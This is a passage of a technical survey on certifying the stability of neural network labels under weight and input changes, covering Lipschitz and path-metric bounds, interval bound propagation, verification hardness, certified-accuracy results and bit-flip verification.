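|m(t) − m(0)| ≤ ∫₀ᵗ ℓ(s)·‖θ′(s)‖ ds

This follows from dividing the path into short steps. Each step changes the margin by at most about ℓ(s) times the step's length, and summing these bounds gives the integral as the steps shrink. On a straight path the speed is constant and equals the distance between the two networks, so the bound depends on the average sensitivity over the stretch rather than the maximum. The result is a proof only if we have an upper limit on ℓ(s) at every s, and measuring ℓ(s) at a few points doesn't provide one.

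### How far each bound reaches in the two-neuron example

In the example with b = 3 and x = 1, the margin at t = 0 is 1. The straight path moves at speed 4, because each of the four weights changes by 2. At time t the score's sensitivity to the weights is 2√2·√((1−t)² + t²), which is 2.83 at both ends and 2 in the middle. Setting each bound equal to the margin of 1 gives the following limits, rounded down.

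| Bound | Largest change up to t | Label fixed for t below |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 8√2·t | 0.088 |
| Local constant, integrated | ∫₀ᵗ 8√2·√((1−s)² + s²) ds | 0.092 |
| Path-metric | 8t | 0.125 |
| True change | 8t − 8t² | 0.146 |

Integrating the local constant improves the bound little, because the sensitivity has hardly fallen by the time the margin runs out. Most of the remaining gap arises because a Lipschitz bound assumes that all of the movement is in the most harmful direction, while half of it goes into the second neuron, whose weights start at zero and at first have almost no effect on the score.

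The path-metric gives a tighter bound because it measures changes in the products of the weights. It still adds the second neuron's gain to the first neuron's loss, even though the gain offsets part of the loss.

The same path-metric argument, applied backward from network B, also certifies the label for t above 0.875. The middle 75% of the path remains undecided. The label differs on 71% of the path, so only about 4% is stable without being certified, which is unusually good.

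### A failed certificate

When B(t) exceeds the margin, the certificate no longer proves that the label is fixed, but the label may still not change. With b = 1 in the example, the score starts at 3, falls to 1 at the midpoint and returns to 3, so the label of x = 1 never changes. But the path-metric certifies the label only for t below 0.375 and, working backward from the end of the path, for t above 0.625.

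The gap can be much larger in real networks. Evans and Tanner pruned a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that pruning would activate, and followed one input whose margin was 2.55. With 10% of the weights removed, their upper bound on the loss of margin was 1.61, which guaranteed that the label had not changed. From 11% the bound exceeded the margin, but the label did not flip until 17%. At 16% the bound was 57.8, about 44 times the actual loss of 1.32.

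Even the result at 10% is not a certificate. Evans and Tanner describe the threshold as provable under their assumptions, but they estimated L from the slope of the logits at a single weight setting, and the slope may be steeper at other settings. For example, the score v·ReLU(w) + 1 has zero slope with respect to both weights at w = v = 0. Using that slope as L would certify every change to w and v, yet the score falls from 1 to −3 at w = 2 and v = −2.

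### Continuity is not label stability

Some papers prove that a network changes continuously along a path, which sounds close to label stability and is much weaker. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, mix the weights of two language models that share an origin. One usually answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. Assuming that the activations in every layer stay bounded, they prove that

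‖h_λ − h_λ′‖ ≤ C·|λ − λ′|

where h_λ is the vector of final-layer activations when the reasoning model has weight λ in the mixture. The constant C adds up one term per layer, as in the layer-by-layer bound.

The proof shows that C is finite but doesn't give its value or compare it with any margin, and without that comparison we can't conclude that a label stays fixed along the path. The score along the two-neuron path satisfies an inequality of the same form with C = 8, yet the label flips twice.

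Experiments by Yang and colleagues show how a smooth change inside a network can reverse a discrete choice. For 50 mathematics problems, they examined the activations at the marker that opens a stretch of written reasoning. The main direction of variation among the mixed models had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. Whether the models wrote out their reasoning changed far more abruptly. Across five mathematics benchmarks, mixtures of one pair of 4-billion-parameter models produced the marker in none of their responses at λ = 0.3, in 64% at λ = 0.5 and in all of them at λ = 0.7. These figures are shares of randomly sampled responses rather than labels in the strict sense.

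Turning such a theorem into a certificate requires a number for C and the margin of a particular prediction. If both models have the same final-layer weights, the predicted next token c stays fixed from λ = 0 as long as λ·C·‖w_c − w_j‖ is smaller than the gap between c and j for every rival token j. If the final layer also changes, the bound must include the effect of that change.

### Inputs on the decision boundary

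The certificate needs a positive margin, but a classifier can't have one everywhere on a connected set of inputs where at least two labels occur. Examples of connected sets are an interval and the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the classifier uses a single score, that score is positive at some inputs in the set and negative at others, so it must be zero somewhere in the set, and the margin there is zero too.

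With several classes, consider for each class the set of inputs on which its logit is strictly the largest. These sets don't overlap, and each is open, meaning that a small enough move from any input in the set stays inside it. A connected set can't be divided completely into two or more nonempty open pieces that don't overlap. So if a connected set of inputs contains points from more than one class's set, it also contains an input that belongs to none of them, where the two largest logits tie.

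At a tie, raising the output bias of one of the tied classes by any amount decides the label. Inputs close to the tie have margins close to zero, so a small change in bias can change their labels too. No method can therefore certify a positive radius of weight changes that is safe for all inputs. In network A, the tie is at x = 0.75. The input 0.7501 has a margin of 0.0004, and raising b by 0.0005 changes its label.

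The corresponding fact about input changes is well known. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) states that local robustness clearly can't hold at every point unless the model is degenerate. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that every non-constant classifier on real-valued inputs has a point with no positive safe radius. Their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" is too strong, because the proof only rules out a guarantee for every input. The smallest margin is still positive on any finite test set without ties and on any closed, bounded region of inputs that avoids the boundary.

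A sensible certificate therefore leaves some inputs out. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* does this by adding an output class for inputs it can't certify, and the same idea works for weight changes. Among inputs between 0 and 2, the path-metric bound certifies all those below 0.73 or above 0.77 over the first hundredth of the path from A to B. In the uncertified band, inputs from 0.75 to about 0.765 change label because the boundary moves across them.

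The labels determine where the decision boundary is, so moving the boundary always changes the labels of some inputs. Fine-tuning usually aims to change some labels, so any useful claim about label stability during fine-tuning has to specify which inputs should keep theirs.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Loose bounds would matter less if we could compute the exact Lipschitz constant, the smallest valid L. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing this constant for changes in the input is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

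Even a rough approximation of the Lipschitz constant is hard to guarantee in the worst case, as Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. To see why, take a two-layer network without biases and apply one more ReLU to its score. The new network is constant, with Lipschitz constant zero, exactly when the original score is never positive. An approximation within any factor must distinguish zero from every positive number, so computing one would also determine whether the original network ever assigns the positive label.

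Checking labels directly, without Lipschitz constants, is also computationally hard. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced an exact solver, proved that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. Each ReLU is either on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-hard even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, and even when a fixed gap between acceptable and unacceptable outputs rules out near-ties.

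These theorems concern fixed weights and varying inputs, but the hardness also applies to sets of weights. If a new first layer receives the constant input 1 and has nonnegative weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it outputs those weights unchanged, and the rest of the network receives them as inputs. Checking all values of these weights within given intervals is therefore as hard as checking a box of inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formalizes this kind of question for memory faults, with a separate interval for each stored weight. A weight that the network uses in many places, as in a convolution, must then change in all of them together.

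The problem is hard in the worst case, but checking one input along one straight path is a much smaller problem. Only t varies, and the margin is piecewise polynomial in t. In the two-neuron example, solving a quadratic gave the exact answer. But the number of pieces can grow quickly with depth.

A certificate is also sound with any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a looser bound gives a smaller certified radius. For input changes, the standard bound is the product of the layers' norms. Scaman and Virmaux studied an idealized case in which each weight matrix stretches mainly one direction and these directions are random. In that case, the product is too large by a factor of at least about π for each layer after the first, or about 100 in total for five layers.

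### Paths along which nothing changes

On some paths, a norm bound fails to certify the labels almost immediately, even though a line of algebra proves that every label is fixed. Rescaling is the simplest case. Suppose the active neuron of network A moves from (2, 2) to (2λ, 2/λ) as λ rises from 1 to 1,000. The factors of λ cancel, so the function never changes. But at x = 1 the layer-by-layer bound on the change in output is 8(λ − 1), which exceeds the margin of 1 once λ passes 1.125. The algebraic proof doesn't depend on a margin, so it covers every input, including the one on the decision boundary.

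The path-metric bound is zero along this rescaling curve, but it can grow along other paths that leave the function unchanged. On the arc from A to B, for example, the path-metric distance from the start is 8sin²(πt/2), which reaches the margin of 1 at t ≈ 0.23. The layer-by-layer bound stops certifying the labels earlier, at t ≈ 0.08.

Finding all such paths is difficult because deep networks have symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes all the weight settings that compute a given function, for a class of three-layer "bottleneck" networks with no exceptional coincidences among their weights. This description gives a polynomial-time test of whether two settings compute the same function. Labels can still change along the straight line between two settings that pass the test, as networks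 A and B show.

A proof can also combine algebra with a margin certificate. Suppose the active neuron's weights change from (2, 2) to (2000, 0.00201). Comparing the two settings directly gives a useless bound, but the new weights are very close to the rescaled copy (2000, 0.002). The algebra shows that the label stays fixed along the curve from (2, 2) to that copy. The remaining step changes the score at x = 1 by at most 2000 × 0.00001 = 0.02, well below the margin of 1, so the label of x = 1 stays fixed along both parts of the path.

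## Lipschitz certificates for input changes

Margin certificates matured on a different problem, in which the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The motivation was adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but to which the network gives a different label. The certificate has the same form as for weights, except that L now limits how fast the logits change with the input, measured in the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. The label of x stays the same under every change smaller than

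m(x)/(√2·L)

where m(x) is the margin at x. Running the network once gives m(x). L depends only on the weights, so one computation of L serves every input, and each certificate then costs about as much as an ordinary prediction.

Researchers usually report a network's certified accuracy at a radius ε. This is the percentage of test inputs that the network labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. The network's accuracy under the worst input changes within ε lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest known attack.

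When L is large, even a large margin guarantees the label only over a short distance. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only about 0.34, which guaranteed its label for any change up to a distance of 0.24.

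### Training for a large certified radius

Doubling every logit doubles both the margin and L, so the certified radius doesn't change. To increase the radius, training has to raise the ratio of the margin to L. In the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues, each training step estimates L and adds √2·c·L to every logit except the true class's, where c is the radius the user wants. The true class then has the largest logit only if its certified radius exceeds c, so minimizing the ordinary training loss favors certified predictions. Estimating L adds about as much computation as one more example in each batch.

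Tsuzuku and colleagues also measured where certificates lose strength, using a small classifier of 28×28-pixel images. They compared four quantities in turn: the L they could compute, the true Lipschitz constant over all inputs, the constant near a particular input, and the smallest input change an attack could find that altered the label.

| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
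|---|---|---|
| Computed L instead of the true constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| One constant for all inputs instead of a local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of the actual distance to a label change | 1.82 | 1.15 |

These factors are estimates, because a search for steep slopes can miss the steepest one. Still, nearly all of the loss on the ordinary network came from computing L badly. The median certified radius was 0.012 with ordinary training and 1.02 with the new method. The new radius is larger than the median size of the attacks that fooled the ordinary network (0.97).

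This robustness lowers accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, with a median certified radius of 0.029. A modified version with a median radius above 0.08 was only 86% accurate. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless.

### A separate test for each rival class

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* builds the pairwise test into training. Let j be the predicted class, and for each other class i let K_ij bound how fast the difference between logits j and i can change with the input. The label is fixed within radius ε if

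f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε·K_ij for every i ≠ j

where f_i is the logit of class i. The extra output class described earlier implements this test. Its logit is the largest value of f_i(x) + ε·K_ij over the rival classes, so it beats the predicted class whenever the test fails. Training uses a standard loss and treats the extra class as always wrong. Lipschitz-margin training raises every rival logit by the same amount. The extra class responds only to the rival closest to overtaking, so the network doesn't have to spend effort on boundaries that are already far away.

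The resulting networks reached 63% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1.58, about 15 percentage points above the best earlier deterministic methods, and 58% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, about 7 points above them. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took less than half a second.

A single global constant must cover the steepest point anywhere, including regions that contain no realistic images. However, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε, another classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies all of them with one global constant. Two certified inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. We can therefore draw a boundary halfway between differently labeled inputs and use the distance to it as the score. This score has slope 1 everywhere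 and exceeds ε at every input in the set.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier. A search of the trained networks found slopes of up to 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Replacing the computed bound with the steepest slope found would raise the CIFAR-10 figure from 58% to 64%, so a better calculation of the global constant could add at most about six points for that network.

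Local constants remain useful for networks that were not trained this way. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes a Lipschitz bound L that is guaranteed only within distance ε of a given input x, so the certified radius is the smaller of m(x)/(√2·L) and ε.

### Why products of norms are loose

The standard Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' operator norms (called spectral norms when lengths are Euclidean). It can exceed the true constant because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

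An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves the length of every vector. All its stretching factors are 1, so there are no directions to mismatch, and a product of orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal. Most designs therefore make each layer orthogonal or nearly so. If no layer can increase a distance, neither can the network, and L = 1 by construction. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers:

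- A penalty in the training loss pulls each matrix toward orthogonality. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, but the penalty doesn't guarantee a strict limit.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ minus its transpose is orthogonal.
- The optimizer itself moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

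The activation function also matters. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but its two layers each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, even though the slope of |x| never exceeds 1. If each layer's norm must be at most 1, this construction can produce only half of |x|. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore replace ReLU with functions that discard less information, such as one that sorts pairs of activations.

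Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, also loosen the bound. If a block computes x + g(x) and g has constant 1, the standard bound is 2 for one block and 2³², about four billion, for 32 blocks. LiResNet, which Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes g linear and puts the activation after the sum. The block's linear part is then a single matrix I + W, whose norm can be computed directly. If W = −0.5I, for instance, the separate bounds add up to 1.5, but I + W has norm 0.5.

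Other designs keep an activation inside the residual branch. One kind of layer computes

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. Adding the constants of the two terms gives 3, but the true constant is at most 1. The layer takes one step downhill on a convex function, and such a step never moves two points apart if it isn't too long. These connections also repair ReLU's weakness. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded region.

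### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extend Lipschitz certification to networks with billions of parameters. Murray (2026) cites this work in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The LipNeXt network keeps its matrices orthogonal by updating them with small rotations, and it replaces convolutions with a simpler operation that shifts some channels of the image by one pixel. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

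The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, at three ℓ2 radii, for pixel values between 0 and 1. BRONet is a strong 2025 design that also uses orthogonal layers. The networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) also trained on computer-generated images.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
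| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 has risen from 58% to 82% in five years. But the radius is small, enough to change one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in the image by about two-thirds of a step each.

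On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images. A second model, trained for radius 1, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius and 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images. The best earlier certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues list at radius 1 is 14.2%.

Size explains only part of this progress. BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 with just 86 million parameters, helped by generated images that LipNeXt didn't use. On CIFAR-10, such images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters from 73.2% to 79.2%. Without them, enlarging the model from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

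Standard attention in transformers has no global Lipschitz bound, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### When every pixel may change

Many applications need a different measure of change, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. In this norm, a radius of 8/255 allows every color value to change by up to 8 steps at once. The simplest way to make a network 1-Lipschitz in this norm is to keep the sum of the absolute weights in each row at most 1 and use any 1-Lipschitz activation on each neuron. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that this design is severely limited, however large the network.

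If a network must tell whether any of d inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1, a certified radius of 1/2 is possible because any two different input vectors are at ℓ∞ distance 1. The score max(x₁, …, x_d) − 1/2 achieves this radius. But if a neuron's weights must sum to 1, that total has to be divided among the d inputs. With a weight of 1/d on each, the neuron's output is 0 when all the inputs are 0 and 1/d when exactly one is 1. Even with the threshold halfway between, the certified radius is only 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

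The theorem shows that adding layers doesn't help. For every non-constant yes-or-no function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which no network of this design can certify a radius above 1/(2d). The networks also can't approximate the maximum of their inputs well. Both problems come from combining limited weights with neuron-by-neuron activations, and letting neurons compare their inputs directly avoids them.

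Sorting activations in pairs does this only in deep networks, because computing every yes-or-no function of d inputs that way takes depth proportional to d. If each neuron instead outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, two layers are enough for any such function. SortNet, proposed in the same paper, generalizes both ideas. It certified 93.4% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, and 56.9% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255.

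Interval bound propagation is an alternative to Lipschitz networks here. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, and trains the network on the worst case within those bounds. Every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing results takes care. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several interval-based methods across this whole trade-off. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than it seemed, especially at larger radii. The ℓ2 results show the same trade-off. AOL, a 2022 design, reached 49.0% certified accuracy at radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10 when trained without generated images. This was higher than either LipNeXt model trained without them, but AOL classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

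### Branch-and-bound verifiers

A verifier can often prove more about an ordinary network than a Lipschitz bound can, because it examines the neurons that matter for a particular input. It first computes bounds on every neuron over the allowed set of inputs. If these bounds don't prove that the label stays fixed, it splits the problem into cases. For example, if a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 3, the verifier treats the ranges below and above zero separately. The ReLU is linear in each range, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. This search is complete for ReLU networks, which means that with enough time it always finds a proof or a counterexample.

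Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools took part in the final round. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, with no bonus for speed. The rules allowed up to six hours per benchmark, enough for 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each.

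Murray reports that a Lipschitz check takes milliseconds per input, but also shows that rounding errors can make Lipschitz certificates false. These certificates suit very large networks or test sets, provided the network was trained for them, while verifiers suit networks of moderate size that have already been trained in the ordinary way.

### From inputs to weights

Some of this carries over directly to weight changes. Suppose that only the first layer changes, from W to W + ΔW. For a fixed input x, its weighted sums change from Wx + b to

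Wx + b + ΔW·x

so the rest of the network behaves as if something had shifted its input by ΔW·x. The length of this shift is at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖. In a network whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz, a certified radius r for changes to x therefore becomes a certified radius of r/‖x‖ for ‖ΔW‖.

For a CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 27.7. A certified radius of 36/255 for this image guarantees that its label stays fixed if ‖ΔW‖ is below 0.0051, about half a percent of the norm of an orthogonal layer. A weight change has a larger effect on an input with a larger norm, and the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input doesn't capture this.

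When several layers change, their effects multiply. With two linear layers, the output changes by

W₂·ΔW₁·x + ΔW₂·W₁·x + ΔW₂·ΔW₁·x

and the last term has no counterpart when only the input moves. The changed layers may also stretch vectors more than the originals did. In a network of N layers without biases, each of norm at most 1, changing every matrix by up to η in norm moves the logits by at most

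‖x‖·((1 + η)^N − 1)

With 32 layers and the same image and margin, η must stay below about 0.00016, roughly 1/32 of the limit for the first layer alone.

If all the matrices in two networks have norm at most 1, so do all the matrices on the straight path between them, and the growth factor disappears. The label stays fixed up to time t as long as the starting margin is greater than √2·t·‖x‖ times the sum, over layers, of the norm of the difference between the two networks' matrices. But independently trained orthogonal matrices can be far apart. If one network has the identity matrix in some layer and the other has its negative, that layer's matrix is zero at the midpoint. The midpoint network then gives every input the same output, even though every network on the path has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the input.

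Hu and colleagues faced a related problem during training, because their optimizer periodically averages the current weights with earlier ones, and ordinary averaging would make the matrices no longer orthogonal. They instead return to the earlier matrix and apply about half of the rotation since then.

A network with a small input constant can also have a very large parameter constant. Lipschitz-margin training and globally robust networks limit only the product of the layers' norms, so rescaling can still make one layer's norm very large and another's very small. If one layer has norm 1,000 and the next 0.001, changing the second matrix by 0.001 in norm could move the output by up to ‖x‖. Limiting every layer's norm to 1 prevents this.

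Designers can also give a network a small parameter constant from the start. Béthune and colleagues did this for privacy, according to Brau and colleagues. The bound limits how much any one training example can affect the weights, and so determines how much random noise training must add to hide that example. Béthune and colleagues compute the bound layer by layer, before the network processes any data.

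## Certificates that cover every weight setting in a box

Software can also certify a label without a Lipschitz constant, by bounding the logits over a whole set of weight settings. The set is usually a box, in which each weight can take any value between its lower and upper limits, independently of the others. If x has the same label at every setting in the box, its label stays fixed along every path inside the box. The label also stays the same after a jump from one setting in the box to another, such as a jump caused by rounding. A straight path lies entirely in the box if both its ends do, so only the ends need to be checked.

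Stability across a whole box of weight settings is a much stronger claim than stability along a single path, so it is harder to prove and more often false. If each of a million weights can move by up to ε, the corners of the box lie at a Euclidean distance of 1,000ε from its center. If a label changes at even one corner, the certificate fails, even if the path of interest stays far from that corner.

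### The two-neuron network in a box

Take network A with b = 3 and x = 1, and let each of its four weights move by up to ε while b stays fixed. Both weights of the first neuron are at least 2 − ε, so the neuron contributes at least (2 − ε)². The second neuron's weights lie between −ε and ε. Its ReLU outputs at most ε, and its outgoing weight is at least −ε, so it contributes at least −ε². The score is therefore at least

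(2 − ε)² − ε² − 3 = 1 − 4ε

which is positive for every ε below 0.25. No larger limit would work, because at ε = 0.25 the weights (1.75, 1.75) and (0.25, −0.25) give a score of exactly zero. If b could also move by ε, the limit would fall to 0.2.

On the straight path from A to B, each weight has moved by 2t at time t. The box therefore certifies the label for t below 0.125, the same range as the path-metric bound. The label flips at about 0.146.

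A box that fits the path more closely certifies more of it. The first neuron's weights only fall along the path and the second's only rise, so in the smallest box containing the path up to time t, the first pair ranges from 2 − 2t to 2 and the second from 0 to 2t. The lowest score in that box is 4(1 − t)² − 3, which stays positive for t below about 0.134. A gap remains because the box still includes settings the path never visits, where the first neuron's weights have shrunk but the second's haven't grown.

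This calculation is interval bound propagation, applied to the weights as well as the neurons. Researchers also use it for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random. In the example, it gives the exact minimum score over the box because each weight appears only once in the formula for the score.

In a deeper network, one neuron's output can affect the same logit through many paths, and interval arithmetic treats each use of that output as a separate unknown. Suppose a neuron's output h lies between 1 and 2, two later neurons both copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. The intervals can widen at each layer by a factor of up to the largest row sum of absolute weights, much as in the closed-form norm bounds. A ReLU whose input interval contains no positive values stops this growth,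 because it outputs exactly zero.

### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Linear functions preserve some of the dependence that intervals lose. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method of this kind from input changes to weight changes. It considers fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Suppose only layer N changes, and each of its weights may move by up to ε. For an input x, the method works as follows.

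1. Run the network up to layer N. As in the single-layer bound of Tsai and colleagues, each weighted sum in layer N can then move by at most εS, where S is the sum of the absolute activations entering the layer.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If its input y is certainly positive, both lines equal y, and if y is certainly negative, both are zero. If y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, both lines have slope u/(u − l). The lower one passes through the origin and the upper one crosses zero at y = l.
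3. Repeat this for the later layers, using the lines already found to limit each neuron's input.
4. Trace each logit back to layer N by substituting these lines for the ReLUs. To find an upper bound on the logit, use the upper line where a ReLU's output has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, do the reverse. The result is two linear functions of the changed weights, one never above the logit and one never below it.
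5. Find the lowest and highest values of these functions in the box. This takes no search, because a linear function reaches its extremes when every weight moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its coefficient.
6. Certify the label if the lowest possible logit of the predicted class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

For example, take a neuron whose weighted sum is 1, with S = 20 and ε = 0.1. The sum can range from −1 to 3, so the lines have slope 0.75, and the ReLU's output lies between 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). At y = −1 the lower line allows an output of −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The lines therefore lose some precision at each uncertain neuron, but they keep the relation between neurons that depend on the same weights.

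A larger ε only weakens the bounds, so Weng and colleagues find the largest certifiable value by bisection. They test a value of ε, then try a larger one if the certificate succeeds or a smaller one if it fails, halving the remaining range each time.

The last step also loses precision because it bounds each logit separately. If a weight change raises two logits together, their difference may hardly change, but the test still compares the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other.

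When several layers change, a changed weight multiplies an activation that has changed too, and the product is no longer linear. Weng and colleagues then use the linear bounds up to the next changed layer and intervals from there on. Suppose the activations entering that layer have midpoints m and half-widths ρ. A neuron with original weights w then has a weighted sum within

Σ|w_i|ρ_i + ε·Σ(|m_i| + ρ_i)

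of its value at the midpoints. The published formula for the lower limit has a sign error, adding the term ε·Σ|m_i| where it should subtract it. For a single weight of 1, an activation of exactly 1 and ε = 0.1, the published formula gives a lower limit of 1.1, while the true minimum is 0.9. Certificates for one layer at a time don't use this formula.

### What the gap between certificates and attacks measures

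Weng and colleagues computed certified radii for the last four layers of ten-layer networks. They compared these radii with the weight changes made by an attack that alters a single layer, trying to give chosen images chosen labels without changing the labels of other images. The table gives the attack's largest change to any one weight.

| Changed layer | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attack |
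|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

At layer 7 of the MNIST network, the attack's change is about 21,000 times the certified radius. At layer 10 it is about nine times as large.

These ratios don't measure how loose the certificates are. An image's true radius lies between its certified radius and the size of any change that flips its label. The attack had to flip several labels while preserving many others, so a smaller change might well have flipped any one of them. The certified figures also combine many images into one number per layer, in a way the paper's main text doesn't explain, so the two columns may describe different images.

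Layer 10 helps to separate these effects. There is no ReLU between its weights and the logits, so the certified radius for each image is exact. It equals m/(2S), where m is the margin, because some weight change reduces the margin by the full 2εS that the earlier final-layer bound allows. Loose bounds therefore explain none of the factor of nine at that layer.

From layer 10 to layer 7, the attack's weight change shrinks by less than half, while the certified radius shrinks by a factor of about 4,000. Weng and colleagues attribute the fall in certified radius to bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers, which probably explains much of it. They also take the shared trend as a sign that earlier layers are more fragile. The attack sizes mildly support that conclusion, but the certified radii give it little support, because loosening bounds would produce the same trend even if all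 layers were equally robust.

### Certified radii as a guide to quantization

Weng and colleagues also used certified radii to improve quantization. They required each quantized weight to stay within a set distance of its original value. For each layer, they set this distance to a percentile, usually the median, of the certified radii computed for 100 training images.

A median limit doesn't certify every image, since about half of the 100 images have certified radii below it. Even the smallest of the 100 radii would not guarantee those images' labels after quantization, because each radius assumes that only one layer changes, while quantization changes every layer.

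In practice, the limit still raised the test accuracy of a quantized eight-layer network for photographs of house numbers by around 10%. For a six-layer network with 6-bit weights, accuracy was 83.4% with the smallest of the 100 radii, 83% with the largest, and 76.1% with ten times the largest.

The algorithm may not have met the limits exactly. Its 6-bit grid has only 33 values per layer, too few to keep thousands of ordinary weights within a few millionths of their original values. The algorithm applies the distance limit to one copy of the weights and the grid to another, and pulls the two copies together. Where the certified radii are as small as in layer 7 above, the limit can therefore only pull the quantized weights toward their original values.

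### Flipped bits

Some weight changes are large but affect only one parameter. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier, a tool for such changes. It takes a quantized network, which stores each parameter as a Q-bit integer and multiplies it by the layer's step size. The tool checks whether every input in a given region keeps its label no matter which single parameter changes, by up to n flipped bits.

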